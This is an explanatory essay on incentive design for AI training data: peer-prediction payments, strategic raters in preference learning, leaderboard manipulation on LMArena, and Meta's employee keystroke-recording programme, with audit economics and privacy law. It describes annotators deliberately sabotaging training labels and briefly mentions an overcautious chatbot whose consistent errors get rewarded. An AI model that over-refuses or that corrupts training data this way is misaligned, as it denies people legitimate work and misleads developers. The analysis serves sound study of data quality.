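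An internal guide that Cox obtained tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Instead, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and unusually quick work. The guide also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since that would help contractors hide their AI use. This may work for a while, but an honest contractor who writes like a chatbot can't find out what to change. The threat of dismissal also gives contractors who have used AI a strong reason not to say so. If they stay silent, the developer can't mark the affected labels.

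### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Economists and computer scientists have looked for payments that encourage honest work when nobody knows the right answers. In *peer prediction*, an annotator's pay depends on how their answers relate to another annotator's. The original version required the designer to know in advance how the answers would be correlated. A later scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh, for questions with two possible answers, avoids this by using several items. It rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same item, then reduces that reward if their answers to different items also match.

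Suppose 90% of a set of messages are safe and 10% are unsafe. Ana answers "safe" to everything without reading, and her partner Ben is always correct. They agree on 90% of the messages. But if we compare Ana's answer on one message with Ben's answer on a different one, they also agree 90% of the time, because Ana's answer doesn't depend on the message. Her payment is the first rate minus the second, or 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.

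Now suppose both annotators are accurate, so they agree on every item. On two different messages, both say "safe" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both say "unsafe" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Each earns 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The subtraction removes the reward for guessing the more common answer but still rewards annotators for examining the messages.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Their version gives credit for any pair of answers that tend to occur together, which might include "insult" from one annotator and "threat" from the other. The designer has to know which pairs are positively correlated or estimate this from many completed tasks. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no set of strategies pays more in equilibrium than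 honest reporting, and that honest reporting pays strictly more than answering without looking at the task.

### How the scheme fails

That proof is about how annotators report what they noticed in each item, so it does not cover annotators who agree to base their answers on something else. The table shows the average payment for several pairs of annotators labelling the same messages.

| What the two annotators do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Payment |
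|---|---|---|---|
| One always says "safe", the other is accurate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both are accurate | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 0.82 | 0.705 | 0.115 |
| Both copy an AI that calls 15% of messages unsafe | 1.00 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| Both say "unsafe" if the number of words is even | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If half the messages have an even number of words, the last pair earns almost three times as much as the accurate pair, even though word counts have nothing to do with safety. The fourth pair doesn't need to conspire. Two strangers who paste the messages into the same overcautious chatbot will earn more than two people who make no mistakes, as long as the chatbot answers consistently. Peer prediction predates the widespread use of language models, and it now pays annotators for the kind of shared error that a developer most wants to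 avoid.

Honest work can also go unrewarded. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines a strong guarantee under which honesty pays at least as well as any other strategy, whatever other people do. But the guarantee requires honesty to pay strictly more than uninformative answers only if the annotator believes the others are honest. An accurate annotator whose partner always says "safe" earns 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, the same as for labeling without reading. If annotators all expect each other to be lazy, none of them has a financial reason to work.

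The guarantees also apply only to average payments. If a company pays a bonus only for scores above a cut-off, annotators may choose a strategy that lowers their average score but improves their chance of getting the bonus. One remedy is to turn the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize, an idea that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) traces back to the original proposal.

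Most of this research is mathematical. In the best-known experiment with real people, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a repeated game that paid them using an earlier form of peer prediction. Players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, whereas most told the truth when their pay didn't depend on one another's answers. Honesty took no more effort than lying in this game, so the result doesn't show what would happen with difficult labelling work. The experiment also tested a different payment rule from the one in the table. Still, the result is a good reason to try any such scheme on a small group before using it to pay a whole workforce.

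### Annotators who want to change the model

Some annotators care about the model as well as their pay. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training. Others may want the model to share their politics or to write the way they like. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

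*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person can gain by misreporting. In a version of its example, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for both qualities. Answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The developer chooses the answer with the higher average rating.

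| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the brevity rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to the warmth rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Average if the brevity rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses A. But the brevity rater can lower their rating of A to zero by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. The developer then chooses B, and the brevity rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.50, while the true average falls from 0.50 to 0.375. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

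A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, any strategyproof method can end up giving them only 1/k of the average satisfaction they could have had, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic result that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce very bad outcomes for the other voters.

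Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, takes the median across raters, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate of those medians. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0, 1 and 1. If the first rater pretends to give it a weight of −5, the average falls from 0.67 to −1, but the median remains 1.

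The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the rater makes, so halving it takes four times as many. Accuracy is lost in two ways. Using the median instead of the average causes a loss that shrinks as more raters join. Uncertainty about each rater's preferences causes a loss that grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this loss the same.

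The median can also ignore a minority. If the three weights were 0, 0 and 1, the median would be 0 and the third rater's wish for warmth would have no effect. The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real language models may not meet, such as each rater's preferences being a weighted sum of known qualities and the developer being able to produce almost any combination of those qualities. They also require comparisons varied enough to reveal each rater's weights. The main results are proofs and were not tested on human raters. The more modest practical lesson is that a developer should keep each rater's answers separate and check how much leaving out one rater changes the model.

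### Rankings built from votes

Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect comparisons from anyone who visits. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site usually turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank attracts customers and investors, so model developers have a stake in the results, and they or their supporters can contribute prompts, votes and models to the evaluation.

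In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested what interested parties could do with that access, using over 100,000 public LMArena votes on 55 models. They simulated voting strategically, choosing prompts selectively and submitting extra models. Each tactic could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining selected prompts with extra models raised one by 45. Most models moved much less, and only nine rose by more than ten places under that combination.

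The researchers did not try this on a live ranking, for ethical reasons. Some simulations added up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about a tenth of the data, but adding less than 2% was enough to raise many models by two or three places. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Strategic votes would also be less effective if voters couldn't tell which models they were judging.

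Choosing prompts that favour a model is the hardest tactic to police because every vote can be sincere. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons about coding and 40% of those about writing, with 1,000 votes on each. Its overall win rate is 50%. If its supporters add 1,000 sincere votes on ordinary coding prompts, the rate rises to 53%, although the model has not improved. Giving the two subjects equal weight would bring it back to 50%. Fleisig and colleagues recommend grouping prompts in this way, but someone has to choose the groups, and supporters could still look for a narrower topic within a group that the model handles well.

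They also suggest verifying voters and looking for people whose votes consistently help one model. To limit the effect of extra models, they tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by poorly performing models. It cut the largest rise from 15 places to eight but increased the average rise from 2.74 to 2.81. A developer choosing a model should therefore treat a lead of two or three places as weak evidence and test the candidates on private prompts from the intended use, with raters who have no connection to the companies.

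### A working protocol for paid annotation

The safest approach is to pay mainly by the hour, with time allowances based on how long careful people take. This removes the reward for rushing, though some people may work slowly. The company can add a small bonus based on a check of finished work. It draws a random sample only after the annotator submits a batch, so annotators can't single out the items that will be checked. Two reviewers then judge those items again without seeing the original labels, as they would for a medical reference set.

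If reviewers check 20 labels in each batch of 400, a score based on four batches rests on 80 labels. For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the bonus should change gradually with the score instead of disappearing at a cut-off. Only items on which both reviewers independently agree should count towards the bonus. This favours easy items, but it avoids reducing someone's pay for a reasonable minority view. The reviewers shouldn't earn more for finding more errors.

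| Score | What it rewards if it affects pay | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Random check of finished work | Matching independent reviewers | Pay a small bonus on it |
| Time per task | Rushing | Diagnosis: look at very fast work and at tasks that take everyone too long |
| Agreement with colleagues | Guessing the majority view | Diagnosis: find unclear instructions |
| Gold questions | Recognising the test | Training and diagnosis, with new questions each time |
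| Peer prediction | Looking at the item, or sharing an irrelevant signal | Diagnosis: investigate very low and very high scores |
| Preference for the stronger model | Recognising its style | Diagnosis over many comparisons |

"Diagnosis" means that a bad score leads to a conversation or more checks, but never directly to lower pay or dismissal. If annotators discover that a bad score does lead directly to either, the score belongs in the first row, and annotators will use the same tricks on it as on any other target.

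The developer should state in the instructions which uses of AI are acceptable. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 of 120 researchers could think of situations in which some AI help was acceptable, such as correcting grammar. Each task can include a box that annotators tick to report such help, without losing pay. If the project needs people's unaided judgement, the developer may have to use a small supervised group. The developer should keep suspected AI labels in the dataset and mark them, so that it can train with and without them and compare the results.

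Most quality controls treat honest disagreement as error, so the dataset should keep every person's answer under a stable code, not only the majority verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many answers in these projects don't express a real preference, and that developers should distinguish a missing preference from a difference between people. Annotators should be able to answer "no preference", and should see some comparisons again a week later with the two responses in the opposite order. If a person keeps choosing whichever response is on the left, their choices are weak evidence of which response they prefer. If two people each choose the same response both times but differ from each other, the disagreement is probably real.

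Measuring disagreement also takes more people per item than most projects use. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* says that most researchers use one to five raters. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the same research found that reliable benchmarks need at least ten. If 30% of people hold a minority view, a random group of three will miss it 34% of the time, compared with 3% for a group of ten. A developer who wants to know how people differ could use a budget of 1,000 labels to collect ten opinions on each of 100 items. If the developer needs only the majority's answer, it is better to cover more items with fewer people on each.

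## Rules for collecting training data from staff

Some employers now collect training data from people they hired to do other work, who, unlike annotators, may not know they are producing it. Their messages, documents and clicks can train AI *agents*, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. Because the same employer sets these people's pay and decides whether they keep their jobs, it has to settle what to tell them, what else it may do with the data, and who will check that it keeps its promises.

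### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that software on their work computers would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company wanted its AI agents to learn skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. One memo said that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

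Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He mentioned safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not explain which data they would exclude. Staff wanted to know more, partly because the software could monitor their use of Gmail. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff the project had passed a privacy review and that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop".

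That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". The promise about appraisal did not address some employees' fear that they were training their replacements.

By June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a full exemption, but the memo did not give the criteria, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

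On 18 June someone discovered that employees throughout the company could open the collected data. A first repair failed, Outlook Business reports, and Meta suspended the programme on 22 June. The exposed files included private conversations and performance data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed them. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review, Futurism reports. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a manager used the data to appraise anyone, but for a time only the policy prevented it.

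In September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. It has not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it trained any model on them.

### Whether staff change what they record

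None of these reports shows that Meta's employees worked differently because of the software. The petition shows that they objected, but those who signed it may have kept using their computers as before. Any change would be hard to detect because the recording began at about the time staff learned of it, leaving no earlier keystrokes for comparison. Older server logs, which show when people opened documents or sent messages, might provide a partial baseline. The pause button could also leave gaps in the data if people used it mainly for certain kinds of work, though a developer can find those gaps if the software logs each pause.

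There is better evidence that people withhold data when they learn that it may train AI. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested this in an online experiment with American workers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* gives results for 971 participants. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched an equivalent video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for the use of answers they had already given. 41% of the first group refused, compared with 25% of the second.

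Those who refused gave up real money, which makes the result more convincing than an opinion poll. But they were deciding whether to release old survey answers, which they had no chance to falsify, and the experiment did not observe anyone at work.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 full-time professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. A language model turned each person's answers, reasoning and conversations with simulated coworkers into reusable guidance. Participants were less likely to let AI systems reuse this material than to let other professionals reuse it. Those who did allow AI to reuse it shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning, so a dataset built from such permissions would underrepresent the discussions behind people's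 decisions.

Skilled workers may have the most to lose by sharing what they know. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a company that gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on their most successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The best workers had in effect taught everyone else, which is good for the company but makes their own skill less scarce. In a survey of 4,000 office workers by the consultancy Adaptavist, reported by Information Age, more than a third said they were hoarding expertise because they feared AI would replace them. The true share could be lower, because hoarding expertise is harder than claiming to in a survey.

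The clearest sign that people are preparing to alter what they submit comes from China. A program called colleague.skill, which turns a worker's documents into instructions for an AI agent, became widely known there in 2026. Within days, a critic named Deng built an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites a document so that it still looks complete and professional but no longer contains the important knowledge. China Daily's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes a trial of the tool on a piece of editorial guidance. The trial shows that altering a document takes little effort, but not that any employee has submitted an altered one. A developer should worry more about an altered document than about a refusal, because a refusal leaves a visible gap.

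In January, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from previous jobs after removing anything confidential (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). If the contractors also choose which files to send, they may leave out their worst work.

### Why rewarding the record can harm the work

An employer could try to overcome this reluctance by paying for good records. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains how such a reward can backfire. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time or attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. When an important task can't be measured at all, a fixed wage with no bonus may be best, provided that people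 will do a reasonable amount of each task anyway. One of the paper's examples is teachers, who may neglect to teach creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

A nurse who both treats patients and records the treatment has the same problem. Suppose the nurse has an hour for each patient and divides it between care and recording in proportion to how much each seems worth. With no bonus, the nurse spends 45 minutes on care and 15 on the record. If a bonus doubles the value of recording, the ratio changes from 3:1 to 3:2, and the nurse spends 36 minutes on care and 24 on the record. The patient gets nine minutes less care, but the chart is fuller, so a developer who sees only the chart may think care has improved.

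The same shift can happen within the record. If the bonus depends on the number of entries and nobody measures their accuracy, a nurse in a hurry may copy the last reading instead of taking a new one.

The theory doesn't predict how large these effects will be in a particular hospital. They should be smaller where staff have to provide care before they can record it truthfully. A nurse has to measure a patient's blood pressure before entering a true reading, so a reward for readings could lead to more real checks, as long as inventing a reading is risky.

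### Separation, delay and pooling

The least intrusive rule is to keep training data away from anyone who decides pay, promotion or dismissal. This gives staff one less reason to write what they think their boss wants to read, without a bonus or a penalty. Meta promised this kind of separation, but the June leak shows that a promise is not enough. The employer also needs separate storage, a short list of people with access, and a log of every time someone opens the data. Someone outside both the model team and the personnel department should read that log.

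Keeping training data separate from decisions about staff makes it harder to act when the data reveal something serious, such as a nurse giving dangerous doses. The employer should keep any exceptions few and state them before collection begins. Otherwise staff will reasonably assume that the data can be used against them. Separation also can't ease staff's fear that the model will replace them, because training the model is the permitted use.

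Waiting before adding staff records to a training set weakens the link between the training data and this year's pay. If a hospital adds March's notes the following January, after the year's appraisals, a nurse has less reason to think about the model while writing them. The delay also gives staff time to point out private material. But the developer receives older data, and the employer has to keep sensitive files for longer, which increases the harm a leak could do to it. A ten-month delay does little for a worker who expects an agent to take over the job in two years.

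Pooling means training on a group's records without using them to judge individuals. The employer can remove names or combine many people's work. This works poorly in small teams, where colleagues can recognise one another's work. Pooling also hides which writers have changed their habits, unless somebody independent keeps a restricted copy that identifies the writers. If rewards are pooled too, each person has less incentive to be careful. When 100 people share a bonus equally, someone whose careful notes add $500 to it receives $5 of that.

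Cullen and colleagues argue for pooling ownership as well. Suppose two engineers both know how to fix a fault, and an agent that could fix it would be worth $10,000 to their employer. If each owns their own data, the employer needs to buy from only one of them, so either may accept $100 rather than lose the sale to the other. If they bargain together, they can ask for thousands. In the researchers' model, both individual ownership and joint bargaining remove the reason to withhold knowledge, but under individual ownership each sale weakens everyone else's position, while joint bargaining divides the gains more evenly. The workers they surveyed preferred individual ownership. In practice, joint bargaining would require a union or a similar body to represent the staff.

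Participants in the study by Song and colleagues expected to be more willing to share with AI if they kept control and received credit. But some wanted acknowledgment and others wanted anonymity, so an employer that names every contributor, or none, will discourage some staff.

### Paying for accuracy and auditing at random

A bonus for accuracy, unlike one for volume, rewards staff for the quality of their entries. To measure accuracy, independent reviewers have to judge some of the entries again, as they would to check paid annotators. These reviews cost money, though, and staff take time from other work to polish their records. They may also stick to cases on which reviewers are sure to agree.

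Random audits can instead make false entries unprofitable. Suppose a writer gains 100 from a false entry but loses 1,000 if caught, including the original 100. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the employer catches more than one false entry in ten.

Auditors usually have to examine more than one in ten entries to catch one in ten false ones, because they miss some. If they recognise half of the false entries they see, they have to examine more than 20% of all entries. A total loss of 5,000 would reduce the share of false entries they must catch to 2% and the share of all entries they must examine to 4%. That saves work, but so large a penalty is hard to justify when the entry may be an honest mistake.

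Auditors also reject some true entries. If they examine 20% of entries and wrongly reject 20% of the true but borderline ones they examine, with a penalty of 1,000, then the expected loss on each true borderline entry is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 40. A doctor who gains less than 40 by recording such a diagnosis will leave it out. An audit meant to stop exaggeration can therefore lead doctors to omit true diagnoses. Auditors will notice this only if they also examine cases without the diagnosis.

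### Medicare's audits of insurers

Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, and it has audited those insurers in this way. It selects some of an insurer's members and asks for a medical record that supports each diagnosis it paid for. If the insurer can't produce one, Medicare can reclaim the payment.

For years the threat of audits was weak. CMS said in May 2025 that its last significant recovery had come from an audit of payments for 2007. It had been auditing about 60 plans a year, and announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plans each year. It also planned to check up to 200 records per plan instead of 35, grow from 40 coders to about 2,000, and finish the overdue audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026.

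How much an insurer has to repay matters as much as how often Medicare audits it. If an insurer reports 50,000 paid diagnoses in a year, and 5,000 of them are false and worth $3,400 each, it gains $17 million. In this example, auditors check 200 of the diagnoses and find 20 false ones. The table shows the insurer's average loss per year under different rules.

| What the insurer pays after an audit | Audited one year in nine | Audited every year |
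|---|---|---|
| The value of the 20 false diagnoses found | About $7,600 | $68,000 |
| The estimated value of all its false diagnoses | $1.9 million | $17 million |
| Three times that value | $5.7 million | $51 million |

Sixty plans out of 550 is roughly one in nine. At that rate, even triple repayment leaves the insurer well ahead. With an audit every year, repaying the full estimate only cancels the gain, so an insurer that cares only about money would have no reason to avoid false diagnoses. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, allows triple damages, but the government has to show that the insurer knew its claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In 2023, Cigna agreed to pay $172 million to settle a case about its diagnosis codes, with no finding of liability.

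The second row of the table depends on *extrapolation*, in which Medicare applies the error rate in a sample to the whole plan. A 2023 rule allowed this for payments from 2018 onwards. Insurers objected that the rule made no allowance for unsupported codes in traditional Medicare's own records, which are used to set the price of each diagnosis. Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its justification without giving the public a proper chance to comment. The government appealed that November. The judgment still allows audits, but without extrapolation they recover only the amounts in the first row.

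These audits also have limits that more money wouldn't remove. They check whether a note supports the code, so a doctor can pass by writing a fuller note about a patient who isn't ill. They don't detect illnesses that nobody recorded. Doctors write most of the diagnoses, but the insurer pays when a diagnosis is unsupported, so the audits deter doctors only if the insurer passes the deterrent on to them.

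### What staff must be told

Developers have a reason to keep the use of the data secret, because people can't tailor their writing to a use they don't know about. In Colombia, visible manipulation of the poverty score began only after officials had learned the formula. Disclosure can also lead people to withhold their data. In the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, explaining AI training reduced the number of people who released their answers by about a fifth. The loss could be more serious if the most experienced people are the ones who refuse.

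But secrets come out, as Meta's internal files did, and staff who discover a hidden use have reason to distrust later promises about appraisal.

Old records can be natural without secrecy, because their writers could not have anticipated the use. *When workers become 'skills'* cites reports that Chinese companies have trained "digital workers" on former employees' chat histories. Those chats are probably candid because nobody asked the employees for consent, and their use is objectionable for the same reason.

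In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes most secret collection unlawful. An employer must have a legal basis for using personal data and must tell staff the purpose when it collects the data from them. It must tell them again before using the data for another purpose, which must be compatible with the original one or have a separate legal justification. Consent is seldom a sound basis, because an employee may be afraid to refuse. An employer that relies on its own legitimate interests instead must weigh them against the employees' rights. Before monitoring staff systematically, an employer must usually assess the risks in writing.

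Member states can add stricter rules. In German workplaces with an elected works council, the council has a say in whether the employer may introduce technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. This gives staff a check on their employer that Meta's internal privacy review did not provide.

Platformer writes that European law prevents Meta from using its monitoring software in Europe. The GDPR doesn't ban all monitoring, but recording nearly everything a person types would be hard to justify as necessary. Keeping the software off European computers doesn't fully protect staff there, because a message sent from Dublin can appear on a screen in California. Meta said it had told staff outside the United States when American colleagues' computers might capture their messages, according to HR Grapevine (2026).

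California, where Meta has its headquarters, requires less. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, larger businesses must tell employees, at or before collection, what kinds of personal information they collect, why, and how long they will keep it. They can't later use it for an incompatible purpose without new notice. The law does not generally require an employee's consent to collection, so an employer that has given proper notice can refuse to let employees opt out. The law also exempts non-profits, which run many American hospitals.

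Neither law requires a developer to publish how much weight a model gives each field. A hospital can tell nurses that their charting will train a model, who will see the charting, and what the hospital will never use it for, without telling them which entries raise a patient's score.
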